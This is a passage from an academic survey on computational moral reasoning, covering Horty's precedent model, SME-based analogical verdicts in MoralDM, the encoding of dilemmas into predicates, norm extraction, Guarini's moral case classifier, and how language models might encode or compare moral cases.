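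SME would handle the three later cases differently. Suppose each factor becomes one statement, such as INJURED(stranger) or PROMISED(person, friend), and SME scores the matches as it did for the bomb dilemmas. The original case then scores 38 out of 47, or 0.81, against both the case with the worse injury and the case with the medicine. Each of these two cases adds one fact, and the score doesn't depend on which side that fact favors. SME would therefore propose helping in both, whereas the reason model requires helping in one and leaves the other open.

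The reason model also handles the restaurant dilemmas differently. Suppose the only factors are that an act prevents a greater harm, that it harms someone, and that it uses someone as a means. The decision in the patio case ranks preventing the greater harm above harming someone. Throwing a guest also uses someone as a means, which is a further reason against acting, so people can distinguish the patio case. If they have already rejected taking the patient's bone marrow because it uses someone as a means, they must also reject throwing the guest. The bomb and the restaurant can't affect the result because they aren't factors.

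But if nobody had listed "using someone as a means" as a factor, the patio and guest cases would have identical factors, and the precedent would require throwing the guest. SME can align stories whose factors nobody has labeled. The reason model also needs a reason for every decision, and Blass and Forbus's descriptions of Illinois court cases didn't include reasons.

### Building a machine's norms from people's decisions

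Canavotto and Horty applied the model to machines in *Piecemeal Knowledge Acquisition for Computational Normative Reasoning* (2022). Their example, as Chroust describes it, is a robot nanny that decides whether a child may stay up past bedtime. It has a record of the parents' past decisions and the factors in each, such as whether the child finished dinner. The parents could supply the record by answering a questionnaire, or the robot could compile it by watching them for several days.

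Canavotto's summary in *Normative Reasoning for AI* (Ciabattoni, Horty and colleagues, 2023) describes norms built this way as "piecemeal, distributed, and responsive to particular circumstances." The parents don't have to write a complete set of bedtime rules in advance. Each can decide cases separately, and they have to weigh two reasons against each other only when those reasons conflict in an actual case.

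The robot would learn the parents' decisions by watching them, but not necessarily their reasons. If a child who finished dinner and did her homework gets to stay up, the robot can't tell which of these mattered. It could ask the parents. Otherwise, it could treat both together as the reason, but the precedent would then apply to fewer later cases.

### When precedents conflict

Two parents will probably contradict each other sooner or later. The original model requires every new decision to leave the whole set of cases consistent, so no decision would be possible once the set contained a contradiction. Canavotto therefore studies a weaker requirement that Horty had suggested, under which a new decision must not add any contradictions.

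One of Canavotto's examples concerns people who have moved abroad and want to change where they pay income tax.

| Person | Against the change | For the change | Decision and reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mr. A | Spent only one month abroad | Permanent job abroad | Refused, because of the one month |
| Mrs. B | Spent only one month abroad | Permanent job and bank account abroad | Granted, because of the job |
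| Mr. C | Spent only one month abroad, owns a house at home | Permanent job abroad | Undecided |

The first two decisions conflict, since the single month outweighed the job in Mr. A's case and the job outweighed the month in Mrs. B's. They still require a refusal for Mr. C. Granting his request would rank the job above the month and the house combined, while Mr. A's case implies the opposite ranking. This contradiction would be new, because Mrs. B had no house at home. Refusing because of the month only repeats a ranking already in Mr. A's case.

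Canavotto restates the requirement in terms of defeaters and supporters. A past case defeats a possible decision if it went the other way, its reason holds in the new case, and the reason for the new decision also held in the past case. A past case supports the decision if it went the same way, the reason for the new decision includes the past case's reason, and the new case has no opposing factors that the past case lacked. The model forbids a decision if it has at least one defeater and no supporters.

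This also guarantees that at least one side can always win. Suppose a decision for one side cites every factor in that side's favor, but a past case defeats it. That case was decided for the other side, its reason also applies now, and it contained every factor the first side can cite. It therefore supports a decision for the other side that cites all of that side's factors. So the model never requires two opposite decisions at once, whereas Olson's axioms, combined with a duty to cure the patient, could make a surgeon's cut both obligatory and impermissible.

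The restatement also makes the model practical. With 20 factors on each side, checking every pair of opposing reasons would take about a trillion comparisons. With 50 past cases for each side, checking defeaters and supporters takes at most 150 comparisons.

Sometimes conflicting precedents allow either outcome. Canavotto suggests preferring a decision that has fewer defeaters than its rival and at least as many supporters. This resembles the voting in MoralDM and has a similar drawback. A parent who makes most bedtime decisions would have more influence on the robot, even if the other parent's reasons were better. Canavotto leaves open how to compare two outcomes when each has some decisions that are better than the other's, and whether a decision that contradicts no precedent is always preferable.

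### Whether broader categories should bind

So far, a precedent has applied only when the cases share specific factors. Canavotto and Horty argue in *The Importance of Intermediate Factors* (2023) that broader categories can make a precedent apply even when the cases share no specific factors.

In their example, Emma folded her clothes but threw her toys on the floor. She turned in her homework but was inattentive in class. Her mother, Jo, concludes that she behaved at home and misbehaved at school, and lets her have ice cream because good behavior at home matters more. Then Max, who made his bed but interrupted his teacher, asks his father, Jack, for ice cream. Max's case has none of Emma's specific factors, but he too behaved at home and misbehaved at school. Jack must follow Jo's decision and say yes if the broader categories count, but her decision doesn't apply to Max if only the specific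 factors count.

Including the categories can also free people from a precedent. Suppose Emma had folded her clothes, turned in her homework and been inattentive, and Jo had decided that the homework outweighed the inattention, so Emma hadn't misbehaved at school. A child who folded her clothes and was inattentive, but didn't turn in homework, would raise a new question, because Jo never weighed good behavior at home against misbehavior at school. If the record included only the specific factors, Jo would seem to have ranked folded clothes above inattention.

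Bench-Capon objects that such categories have no legal standing. Judges have to resolve the issues that legislation and leading precedents identify, but the people who build the computer model usually create the layers between those issues and the facts. Canavotto and Horty accept that this may be true of the areas of law he discusses, but reply that they want to understand reasoning about norms in general, including in AI ethics. A household can agree that behavior at home is an important category. However, whoever writes the categories decides how widely each precedent applies, as the developers of Truth-Teller did when they classified reasons.

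Bench-Capon's other objection is that different facts can establish a category to different degrees. For example, Emma may have behaved well at home while Max barely did. Prakken and van Woerkom (2025), in *Defending the hierarchical result models of precedential constraint*, reply that in some of his examples the category is really a dimension, a feature with ordered values. Chroust's example of a dimension is how strongly a child protests at bedtime, in five steps from no protest to kicking and screaming. This is a form of qualitative reasoning because the model needs only the order of the steps.

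### Programs that use the theory

Chroust implemented Horty's version of the reason model with dimensions in answer set programming, where a programmer states constraints and a solver finds every set of conclusions that satisfies them. Chroust's thesis identifies several limitations of that model and introduces an alternative with a simpler test of which decisions are allowed. Chroust worked out by hand what each model allowed in 20 synthetic cases, then used the results to check that the programs followed the models. This check did not test whether parents would agree with the decisions.

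In *Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture* (Dargasz, 2025), a simulated robot learns reasons while delivering a package across a narrow bridge, where it might push people into the water. People also fall in on their own and drown unless the robot rescues them. If the robot ignores someone in the water, a moral judge tells it that it had a reason to attempt a rescue. The robot then adds a default rule, which applies unless a higher-priority rule overrides it. Further feedback teaches it which rule has priority when it can't both avoid pushing someone and rescue someone else.

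Dargasz uses Horty's theory of default rules rather than the reason model. In the reason model, a precedent ranks reasons only against the factors that were present in the case, whereas Dargasz's robot stores a general priority between two rules. If it learns that rescuing comes first, the priority is the same whether one person or five are on the bridge. Dargasz acknowledges that the framework neglects consequences and their probabilities.

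The robot learned its duties and acted on them in these simulations. Dargasz also compared it with a robot that learned from separate numerical rewards for delivering packages and behaving morally. Such a robot can learn priorities that suit only its training environment, whereas a learned reason applies wherever the same morally relevant facts occur. But the judge in the experiments was a program with fixed rules, so the robot could recover rules that someone had already written, which is easier than learning from people who hesitate or disagree.

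Alcaraz, Knoks and Streit, in *Estimating Weights of Reasons Using Metaheuristics* (2024), replace rankings with numerical weights. In their example, you promised your mother you would eat a piece of cake, but your hungry niece is beside you. The promise and your pleasure each count 2 points toward eating it. Your niece's hunger counts 3 points toward giving it to her and her pleasure counts 2, but she stole a toy earlier, which counts 3 points against rewarding her. If the points simply add up, eating the cake wins 4 to 2. Other facts can strengthen, weaken or cancel a reason. For example, if returning the toy canceled the reason against rewarding her, giving her the cake would win 5 to 4.

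A genetic algorithm can choose the weights, so people don't have to. It tries many sets, keeps those that best reproduce the verdicts in known cases, and varies them to look for better ones. Alcaraz and colleagues report initial experiments with this method.

But many different weights can fit the same decisions. In the promise example, the original decision to help fits weights of 3 for the injury and 2 each for the promise and the medicine, but it also fits weights of 5, 2 and 2. When the friend is waiting for medicine, the first set favors keeping the promise by 4 to 3, and the second favors helping by 5 to 4. Under the reason model, the precedent doesn't settle this case. A system with a single set of weights gives an answer, but may not show that the evidence was equally consistent with the opposite one.

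### Missing factors, bad precedents and open cases

Someone still has to name the factors and say which side each favors. Precedents can do part of this work. Bench-Capon and Atkinson (2021), in *Precedential Constraint*, point out that some precedents constrain how courts get from facts to factors. A past decision might establish, for example, that a broken wrist counts as an injury. This helps people apply a factor consistently once it is on the list, but they still have to decide what the list should contain.

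Adding a factor later also makes old cases ambiguous. Suppose a household has already decided several cases about promises when it starts recording whether a friend is waiting for medicine. The earlier records don't mention medicine, but perhaps nobody asked. If the program assumes that no friend was waiting in those cases, people may be able to distinguish a precedent that should have bound them.

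Bad early decisions are a more serious problem, because the first person to decide a question has no precedents to respect. If that person had left the stranger and gone to lunch, citing the promise, the model would require everyone to do the same in any later case with the same factors. Distinguishing limits the damage, since a danger to the stranger's life would allow a different decision, but it can't correct the original mistake. Correcting it requires someone with the authority to overrule the case. Courts have a hierarchy for this purpose, and parents could delete a decision from the robot's record.

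Horty justifies precedent by arguing that it helps people coordinate. On this view, an earlier decision can deserve respect even if it wasn't the best one, because people with different values need a shared ranking. The argument is good in the bedtime case, where consistency between parents is valuable in itself, but weaker in the case of the injured stranger, who gains nothing from the household's consistency.

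The model also leaves many cases open. The three reasons to help and two reasons to keep a promise in the earlier table allow 21 combinations with at least one reason on each side. The original decision settles only four of them, including the case it decided. If people recognize one more reason for keeping promises, there are 49 combinations, and the decision still settles four.

Courts need some of this freedom so that the law can develop, and a robot could ask for guidance in open cases. Each answer would become a new precedent, so the robot should need to ask less often as its record grows. This suits a nanny robot whose employers are in the next room, but not a driverless car with a second to react. Chroust expects a system in a novel situation to propose a reasoned decision, which can then serve as a precedent. Unless people review those decisions, the machine would set norms as well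 as follow them.

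## Turning a described situation into a structured case

Someone must name the factors in a case before Horty's model can rank reasons, and must turn two stories into predicates such as CAUSES and HARMED before SME can compare them. For MoralDM, a researcher did part of this work, and the language system EA NLU did the rest.

### How EA NLU read a dilemma

In *EA NLU*, Tomai and Forbus (2009) explain the process using Ritov and Baron's dilemma about opening a dam to save fish. A researcher first rewrote the story as three short sentences, leaving out details that MoralDM didn't need, such as how long the dam would open each year. EA NLU's simplified English restricts sentence patterns but not vocabulary, so it can express many ideas, each in only a few ways.

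EA NLU then looked up the words in ResearchCyc, MoralDM's source of common knowledge. It found several meanings for "save", including rescuing someone, keeping something and saving a computer file. Each meaning has roles, such as who performs the rescue and who benefits, and EA NLU filled these from the grammar of the sentence. It also worked out what "them" referred to and how much of the sentence "can" applied to. Because "can" makes saving the fish only a possibility, EA NLU stored the rescue in a separate description of a possible situation.

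In the 2008 experiments, a researcher resolved these ambiguities by hand. Tomai and Forbus later automated this step for the four dilemmas from Ritov and Baron. Their program worked backward from the facts MoralDM's rules required: whether the story involves a choice between acting and not acting, and what each option would cause. It tried to prove these facts, and could assume a reading only if the earlier analysis had identified it as possible.

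| Possible combinations of readings | Assumptions the program checked | Combinations left open |
|---|---|---|
| 62,700 | 6,210 | 2 |
| 7.17 million | 105,000 | 10 |
| 76.3 million | 10,100 | 288 |
| 694 million | 83,300 | 768 |

The program proved the necessary facts in all four dilemmas, and the more ambiguous stories didn't consistently require more work. It left some ambiguities unresolved because the rules didn't depend on them. Most of these were fine distinctions between kinds of things, such as those between several ways of representing "species of fish".

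These distinctions don't affect a rule that depends only on what an act causes. They could affect SME's comparisons, because two stories about fish might match less closely if the program represented the fish differently in each. The test covered only the facts that the rules needed, and a researcher had already simplified the stories.

### One word that changes the precedent

The choice of predicates can determine which precedent a program follows. In the earlier dilemma about throwing a guest onto a bomb, the possible precedents were the patio case and the bone marrow case, and the simplest encoding used HARMED in all three. But in the bone marrow case the virus and the operation both paralyze people, so a researcher could just as reasonably write PARALYZED. The table shows the effect on SME's scores, calculated as before.

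| Predicate in the bone marrow case | Score of bone marrow case | Score of patio case | Verdict copied to the guest case |
|---|---|---|---|
| HARMED | 236/236 = 1.00 | 219/236 = 0.93 | Don't throw the guest |
| PARALYZED | 56/236 = 0.24 | 219/236 = 0.93 | Throw the guest |

Because SME looks for identical predicates, it can't match HARMED with PARALYZED, and it can't match the CAUSES and PREVENTS statements that contain them. Only three shallow statements still match, so the patio case becomes the better precedent.

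Neither encoding is wrong. PARALYZED is closer to the story, while HARMED shows what the story has in common with the others. The risk of tailorability is that a researcher who knows how participants judged the guest case can choose the word that reproduces their verdict, perhaps without realizing it.

Dehghani and colleagues argue that EA NLU greatly reduces this risk because several projects use it and its knowledge base comes from outside the group. A researcher who relies on it has less freedom to invent a predicate for one experiment. But the person who simplifies the story can still write "harm" or "paralyze" and decide which details to omit.

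### Whether the encoding does the real work

Chalmers, French and Hofstadter (1992) raise a broader objection to SME. They use "high-level perception" to mean making sense of complex information at an abstract level, such as seeing one political scandal as another Watergate. In their view, a program that starts with a hand-coded description skips this process and so gives a distorted picture of how people think.

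In a passage collected in Harkness's *Salient Sentence Summary*, Chalmers and colleagues argue that writing a description for SME requires many somewhat arbitrary choices, and that the program's performance is very sensitive to them. They add that the descriptions in SME's published examples were all exactly right for the intended analogy. If so, the people who decided what to write down about the atom and the solar system supplied much of the insight in comparing them.

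Chalmers and colleagues reject using a separate program to supply the descriptions because they think perception cannot be separated from the rest of thought, even in principle. Their program, Copycat, solves puzzles such as "If abc changes to abd, what does aabbcc change to?" It builds its descriptions while it compares the strings, so how it groups the letters in one string depends partly on the others.

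In *Analogy just looks like high level perception* (1998), Forbus, Gentner and colleagues agree that comparing things can change how people see them. They cite an experiment by Medin and colleagues in which people listed what two drawn creatures had in common. Participants said that an ambiguous creature had three prongs when they compared it with a three-pronged one, and four when they compared it with a four-pronged one.

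But Forbus and colleagues deny that this makes perception and comparison inseparable. The lungs and the circulatory system also depend on each other, yet scientists have learned a great deal by studying them separately. On this account, a person might first roughly describe one creature as having some bumps, compare it with the other creature, and then look again to decide which bumps count as prongs.

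The main example is PHINEAS, a program that learns physical theories by analogy. In one test, it received a description of a hot brick cooling in water but had no theory of heat. It found a stored example in which liquid flows until two pressures are equal, and used SME to compare the two situations. It then proposed a process like liquid flow, with temperature in place of pressure. PHINEAS also needed a counterpart for the path along which liquid flows, and it used background knowledge to infer that the brick is in contact with the water. The comparison therefore helped the program extend its description of the brick.

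Forbus and colleagues also accuse Copycat of tailoring, because its designers decided in advance which concepts could match and how easily. They argue that SME is more flexible, and illustrate this with two ways of describing the same facts:

- LOUDER(Fred, Gina) doesn't match BIGGER(Bruno, Peewee), because the relations have different names.
- GREATER(loudness(Fred), loudness(Gina)) does match GREATER(size(Bruno), size(Peewee)). The relation is now the same, and SME allows different dimensions, such as loudness and size, to correspond.

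The second encoding lets SME connect two subjects that nobody had already linked, which Copycat can't do. But the example also supports the critics, since whoever wrote the descriptions determined whether SME would find a match. Forbus and colleagues accept that a comparison's results depend crucially on the descriptions. They also concede that in some of SME's examples, labels such as "heat" were backed by little knowledge.

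They suggest ways to make SME less dependent on exact wording. PHINEAS could match two different predicates if they had a close common ancestor in a hierarchy of concepts and the match improved the analogy. With a hierarchy that classed paralysis as a kind of harm, SME might recover the bone marrow precedent. Someone still has to build the hierarchy, but they have less freedom to design it around one example if it also serves other purposes.

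PHINEAS is a good answer to the claim that no program can combine a separate comparison module with flexible descriptions. It is a weaker defense of MoralDM, because MoralDM encodes a story once and does not return to it when comparing it with others. A person who thinks of the bone marrow case while reading about the restaurant may notice for the first time that the guest's body would serve as a shield. MoralDM can use this fact only if the original encoding includes it. Forbus, Ferguson and colleagues (2017) later listed hand-coded descriptions as one of three limitations of most work on modeling analogy, including some of their own.

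### Extracting norms from 105 sentences

Olson measured how accurately a later version of the group's language system could turn simple sentences into norm frames. The system used 17 rules to find the evaluation in a sentence, 12 to find the behavior and 9 to find the context.

Fifty of the 105 test sentences expressed norms and came from sources such as etiquette books and websites. Olson wrote the other 55 as distractors that mentioned similar behaviors and places. For example, "You should not yell in the library" expresses a norm, while "Karli yelled in the library" does not.

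| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Norms detected | 48 of 50 |
| Distractors correctly ignored | 53 of 55 |
| Detected norms with correct frames | 48 of 48 |

Precision (the share of sentences labeled as norms that were norms) and recall (the share of norms detected) were both 0.96. The system failed to detect "You can play songs at concerts" and wrongly labeled "Jack was reading on the airplane" as a norm.

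Olson then removed a set of scores that help the system choose between similar meanings. For example, the word "eat" could refer to either of two concepts in the knowledge base, having a meal, which Olson had scored 20, or eating, which he had scored 1. Without the scores, the system detected all 50 norms, but its frames were less accurate. Olson gives no figure for the decline because the system no longer chose between meanings consistently.

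The perfect accuracy therefore depended partly on preferences Olson set by hand. These preferences can matter, since a rule against having a meal in the library may not cover a bag of chips. Olson suggests a system could learn the scores from examples or ask the speaker what they meant.

Olson describes the 105 sentences as training data and reports no test on a separate set, so the results may not carry over to new sentences. The system also generalized some norms too far, treating "Karli should not eat in the library" as a rule for everyone.

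An earlier test in *Learning Norms via Natural Language Teachings* (Olson and Forbus, 2021) had similar results. The system detected all 100 sentences that expressed norms and misclassified as norms 4 of 135 others, some of which came from simplified Wikipedia articles. Half of the 100 norm sentences described how common a behavior is, as in "People often sing at recitals", so the scores in the two tests aren't directly comparable.

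Both tasks were much easier than encoding a moral dilemma, because a norm frame doesn't have to record who caused what, or whether harming one person was the means of saving others.

### What language models have changed

It is no longer fair to say, as Dehghani and colleagues did in 2008, that unrestricted language understanding is beyond the state of the art. A current language model can read the original food convoy story and restate it as predicates, without a researcher simplifying the text or choosing between parses. It could also add the reasons missing from Blass and Forbus's Illinois dataset, wherever the court's opinion gave them.

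*Enhancing Structural Mapping with LLM-derived Abstractions for Analogical Reasoning in Narratives* (2026) uses abstractions from a language model to help structural mapping compare stories. These abstractions could solve the problem with the bone marrow case, because a language model can classify both being killed and being paralyzed as harm.

Using a language model as a translator doesn't remove tailorability. The model might write HARMED for one story and INJURED for another, so researchers would probably give it a fixed list of predicates. They would have to choose that list, and could keep revising it or the model's instructions until SME found the precedent they wanted.

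As a safeguard, researchers could fix the model, the instructions and the list before running any comparisons, then have the model encode each dilemma many times and report how often SME's best precedent changed. If the guest case matched the bone marrow case in 60 runs and the patio case in 40, a single successful run would be weak evidence of reliability.

Famous dilemmas pose another problem, because the model's training data probably includes people's opinions about them. Whether the model describes the guest as a means may therefore depend on the usual verdict as well as the story, so unpublished dilemmas would be a better test.

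### Letting the model compare the cases

A language model can also compare cases without SME. *The Curious Case of Analogies* (2025) examines what happens inside models when they do this. One part of the study used pairs of analogous stories with very few words in common. Information about the analogy became easier to detect in the models' middle layers, and the models tended to succeed when their internal representations of the two stories aligned more closely, word by word. The researchers conclude that models perform alignment similar to people's.

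The models were less reliable at applying a relation to something new. The researchers took analogies that a model had got wrong and replaced the initial pairs of entities with pairs from analogies it had got right. This changed the model's behavior in at most 38.4% of cases. They infer that the models still had difficulty transferring the relation in the remaining cases. Models have improved since, so the figure is better evidence of how they can fail than of how often they fail now.

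Superficial changes can also affect a model's judgments. *How Retrieved Past Cases Influence LLM Approval Decisions* (2026) cites research by Zhou and colleagues in which adding text around unchanged content could reverse a model's verdict on whether that content was safe. A moral judge with this weakness might judge the same act differently depending on how it is described.

Some researchers propose guiding models with a collection of decided cases. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) explains that people can often agree on a particular case even if they can't agree on a general principle or how to apply it. Cases are also more detailed than abstract principles, which a model may apply in unexpected ways. A model might identify what the cases have in common and extend it to a new situation, much as lawyers do with precedents.

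There is some evidence that past decisions are a useful basis for deciding new cases. *How Retrieved Past Cases Influence LLM Approval Decisions* reports that Chen and Zhang compared them with high-level rules, and that past decisions led to more accurate answers in most of the communities they studied.

The main experiment in *How Retrieved Past Cases Influence LLM Approval Decisions* shows that past cases can influence a model in unintended ways. The model had to decide whether to approve a borderline case under stated rules. It also saw records of other cases, whose facts and outcomes the researchers varied independently.

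The facts of strong cases made the borderline case seem weaker by contrast, but past approvals made the model more likely to approve. Showing the model a strong case that had been approved could therefore push its decision in opposite directions.

The rules in this experiment were supposed to settle the matter, so neither effect was appropriate. In a system based on precedent, past outcomes should matter, but the contrast effect would still be a mistake. Under Horty's reason model, approving a strong case doesn't count against a weaker one. SME's score for two cases also doesn't depend on the other cases in the library. The experiment concerned approvals rather than moral dilemmas, but a similar effect could make a moderately harmful act seem acceptable because the other cases were atrocities.

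### What a combined system would gain

A combined system could use a language model to write the descriptions and SME to compare them. It could then show a person the statements about the new case, the precedent it chose, and the statements that matched. If the system approved throwing the guest because of the patio case, the person could see that the two acts move different things, correct the description, and run the comparison again.

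This would also help people locate errors. SME always gives the same result for the same descriptions, so if rewording the story changed the verdict, the language model must have encoded the story differently. A language model that delivers a verdict directly can also generate an explanation, but the explanation may not reflect how the model reached the verdict.

The combined system would still have weaknesses from both parts:

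| Error | Source | How someone could find it |
|---|---|---|
| The description includes something false | Language model | Check each statement against the story |
| The same relation has different names in two cases | Language model | Look for unmatched statements with similar meanings |
| The description omits a relevant fact | Language model | Read the story and ask what is missing |
| Details of the setting outweigh a morally relevant relation | SME | See which matches contributed most to the score |

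Omissions are the hardest errors to find. If the language model never records that the guest would be used as a means, the patio case can still be chosen as the best match, and someone who checks only the recorded statements may find them all true. A second language model could encode the story independently and flag any differences, but if it learned from similar text, it might leave out the same fact.

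## Whether likeness to an earlier case justifies a verdict

Even if a program has complete and accurate descriptions and finds the closest precedent, it still needs a reason to copy the verdict. The argument for copying would run roughly as follows:

1. People should judge like cases alike.
2. The more closely two cases match in structure, the more alike they are morally.
3. The verdict stored with the earlier case is right.
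4. The same verdict is therefore right for the new case.

Dehghani and colleagues assume the principle about like cases, but they nearly state the premise about structure. They write that greater structural similarity makes an analogical decision more likely to be "the correct moral one", because similar causal structures or protected values align similar decisions.

### Consistency without correctness

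Most philosophers accept some version of the principle that like cases should be judged alike. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism and Moral Generalism* (2016), both sides of the main disputes about the nature of morality accept supervenience, the claim that two situations can't differ morally unless they also differ in some other way. For example, if throwing a bomb is right in one restaurant, it is right in any situation that is identical in every nonmoral respect.

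Supervenience requires the same verdict only when two cases are identical in every nonmoral respect, and no new case matches a stored one that closely. Someone could accept it and still judge two bomb dilemmas differently because the restaurants had different wallpaper. To be useful to a program, the principle has to cover cases that are merely similar, but a person can judge those differently without contradiction.

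Guarini (2013), in *Case Classification, Similarities, Spaces of Reasons, and Coherences*, defends a more modest version. People who accept that two cases are alike in the ways that matter, but judge them differently, haven't contradicted themselves, but they must explain the different treatment by citing a difference that justifies it. Courts face a similar requirement under Horty's reason model. Two people can both meet such a requirement and still disagree, because one gives more weight to the similarities and the other to the differences.

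Guarini's main example comes from Thomson's 1971 article on abortion. In it, you wake up connected to a violinist whose admirers have kidnapped you because he needs to use your kidneys for nine months. If you disconnect yourself, he will die. Thomson compared this to a pregnancy from rape, since in both cases force has made one life dependent on another. Some people who thought it was permissible to disconnect from the violinist but wrong to have an abortion after rape changed their minds about abortion.

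They could have restored consistency just as well by deciding that you must stay connected. The comparison shows that the two verdicts are hard to reconcile, but not which one to give up. A program that copies verdicts settles this by always keeping the older one.

### The same operation without consent

The premise about structure is easier to test, because SME's scores are simple to calculate. Suppose the library contains a case in which a surgeon removes a kidney from a healthy donor, with the donor's consent, to save a patient's life. The stored verdict is that the operation was acceptable. The table compares this case with two new ones.

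| Statement | Stored case | Donor refused | Younger donor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who acts | DOES(surgeon, operation) | Same | Same |
| Whom the act affects | ACTS-ON(operation, donor) | Same | Same |
| Harm | CAUSES(operation, HARMED(donor)) | Same | Same |
| Benefit | PREVENTS(operation, DIES(patient)) | Same | Same |
| Donor's answer | AGREES(donor, operation) | REFUSES(donor, operation) | Same |
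| Donor's age | OLDER(donor, surgeon) | Same | YOUNGER(donor, surgeon) |
| Similarity to stored case | | 235/252 = 0.93 | 235/252 = 0.93 |

Each new case has one statement that doesn't match, which lowers its score by 17 points. SME would propose "acceptable" for both, although one is a routine transplant and the other is a violent crime.

Changing the formula wouldn't help if the score still depended only on structure. Suppose the fifth statement recorded whether the donor had read about the operation instead of whether the donor had agreed to it. The descriptions would have the same structure, so any purely structural score would be the same, even though only consent is decisive.

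A similarity score could explicitly give consent extra weight, but someone would have to decide in advance that consent matters and how much. No single weight would suit every case. A surgeon needs the donor's agreement, but a police officer doesn't need a burglar's agreement to make an arrest.

If the program stored the reason with each verdict, as Blass and Forbus did in 2015, it could reject the precedent because the new donor refused. But whether the verdict applies to the new case would then depend on the reason, and the similarity score would only determine which reason the program tests.

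In a note to *Particularism, Analogy, and Moral Cognition* (2010), Guarini explains why counting similarities can never be enough. Any two people have infinitely many things in common, since neither is identical to one fish, or to two fish, and so on. Similar reasoning yields infinitely many differences. Somebody has to decide which similarities and differences are relevant before a comparison can begin. In the kidney example, this was decided by the choice of six statements.

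### Features that change sides

The philosopher Jonathan Dancy argues that moral features in general can behave as consent does in these examples. A feature that is a reason for an act in one case may be no reason in another, or a reason against it. This is the basis of his particularism, the view that moral thought doesn't depend on principles.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates the idea with a funny remark. A remark's humor is often a reason to make it, but only if the audience will appreciate it. The humor may be no reason at all if the remark is also offensive, and an especially good reason if the mood is too somber.

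Particularism challenges even programs that use cases instead of rules. If Dancy is right, two cases can share every recorded feature and still deserve different verdicts, because an unrecorded circumstance can change what one of those features counts for. Horty's factors and GenEth's duties are open to this objection because each factor or duty always favors the same side.

Dancy's opponents, known as generalists, reply that these changes may follow a pattern. Sean McKeever and Michael Ridge point out that Kant arguably treated happiness as a reason for an act only if both the happiness and the way of getting it were consistent with the moral law. Whether happiness is a reason would then vary from case to case, but a principle would explain the variation. Other generalists include the circumstances in the reason itself, so that the reason for making the remark is that it is funny, inoffensive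 and welcome.

A program could use either approach if someone recorded the circumstances. But longer reasons seldom recur. Philosophers raise this as an objection to the theory, and it would also be a practical problem for a case library, because fewer precedents would apply.

### A neural network trained on moral cases

Critics asked Dancy how anyone could learn right from wrong without principles. He suggested that artificial neural networks might show how, since they can learn from examples and apply what they learn to new cases without moral rules. Guarini tested this by training a small network called the Moral Case Classifier.

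Guarini trained the network on 59 cases and tested it on 267 more. In each case, Jack or Jill either kills the other or allows the other to die. Most cases add motives, consequences or both, from a list of six motives and eight consequences. The network receives the description one phrase at a time and classifies the act as permissible or impermissible.

The training verdicts followed the views of someone who accepts leaving the violinist but rejects abortion after rape. Allowing someone to die was permissible if it brought freedom from an imposed burden, but killing someone with the same result was not. Guarini then tried inputs unlike any in the training set. The network classified "Jack kills Jill", entered without a motive or consequence, as impermissible. When a meaningless input replaced the action and the only consequence was freedom from an imposed burden, the network classified the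 case as permissible.

Guarini concludes that the network treats killing as a reason against an act and freedom from a burden as a weaker reason for it. The network seems to have learned, rather than been programmed with, what Guarini calls contributory standards, which specify whether a feature counts for or against an act but not how much it weighs.

The network represents each case internally as 24 numbers, so Guarini could measure how close the cases were to one another. In one case, modeled on abortion after rape, Jill kills Jack to free herself from an imposed burden, and so avoids nine months in bed and an invasion of privacy. The network classified this as impermissible, even though its internal representation of the case was closer to those of the permissible cases. A program that used these distances to copy the verdict of the nearer group would therefore have classified the case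 as permissible.

Guarini suggests that a person in a comparable state might be open to changing their mind, which could explain why the violinist example persuades some people. But the finding depends on the distance measure, and Guarini isn't committed to the one used.

The experiment weakens Dancy's suggestion, because a network can learn general standards without anyone stating them. But it is poor evidence that real moral features always favor the same side, because Guarini supplied the training verdicts. If those verdicts already followed such standards, the network would have learned them.

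Guarini also argues from a thought experiment that doesn't rely on the network. A large man is stuck in the only exit from a cave, and everyone else will die unless he moves. In one version they have to kill him, in another they have to wound him gravely, and in a third they only have to ask him to try harder. Even people who would accept all three acts can see that killing him is more like wounding him than like asking him to try harder. Guarini explains that the killing still counts against the act even when saving the others outweighs it. If saving them canceled the objection to killing, killing him would seem much closer to asking him to try harder.

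Although Guarini criticizes particularism, he accepts that a feature's weight can vary. Planning makes a bank robber's killings worse, but in a defensive war, planning how to kill within the laws of war may make killing less bad. His view therefore gives little support to a fixed score for each feature.

A low similarity score can also be misleading. "Jack rapes Jill" and "Huey enslaves Dewey" have no predicate in common, so SME would find nothing to match. Guarini observes that someone who learns the concept of autonomy may come to see them as closely related, because each victim loses control of their own life.

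### When the majority supplies the verdicts

The assumption that the stored verdicts are right also needs defending. MoralDM's developers treated the majority's answers as correct, including the refusal to redirect the food convoy, which leaves 1,000 people to die instead of 100. That verdict may be wrong if omission bias is a mistake.

Voting among precedents can cancel out errors that are independent of one another, but all 12 verdicts in MoralDM's second experiment favored doing nothing. If the same bias produced them, adding more precedents would only let the program repeat the error in more situations.

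One defense of the majority is that people do better if they follow firm rules. Many utilitarians distinguish the standard that makes acts right from the guides people should use day to day, and accept common-sense rules as guides. A rule against causing deaths guards against people overestimating the good they will do. It could also protect a machine from someone who invents a second refugee camp to steal the food.

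Critics answer that the dilemma stipulates the numbers. Nobody has miscounted or lied, so the usual reason for distrusting the calculation doesn't apply, and following the rule leads to the loss of 900 lives. The defense may show that refusing is a good general policy, but not that it is right in this case.

The principle of double effect doesn't support refusal either. The people in the first camp aren't a means of saving anyone, since the food would save the second camp even if the first were empty. A better defense of refusal is that the first camp has a claim to food that is already on its way. But we can't tell from the participants' votes whether they were thinking of this, and MoralDM's rules don't cover it.

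The majority also depends on whom researchers ask. Most of Dehghani's Iranian participants with a protected value for human life would have redirected the convoy, so the opposite verdict would count as correct in that group.

In the supplement to their 2015 paper, Blass and Forbus defend this kind of variation. They imagine a driverless car approaching a one-lane bridge when a child runs out after a ball. The car must either hit the child or go off a cliff and kill its passenger. They argue that two decent people could want different things here, and that the passenger, rather than the engineers, should decide. But on that view, it would be wrong to store the majority's verdict for a passenger who disagrees with it.

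They also make an exception for criminals and psychopaths, whose machines should not follow their norms. This is sensible, but it requires a moral standard that doesn't come from the machine's owner. Olson's moral axioms are one attempt to provide such a standard.

### Predicting answers and reasoning well

A program can match the majority without reasoning well. Kilov, Hendy and colleagues (2026), in *Discerning What Matters*, compare this to mathematics. Many people believe division always makes numbers smaller. A system that perfectly predicted people's answers would reproduce this error, and nobody would call it good at mathematics.

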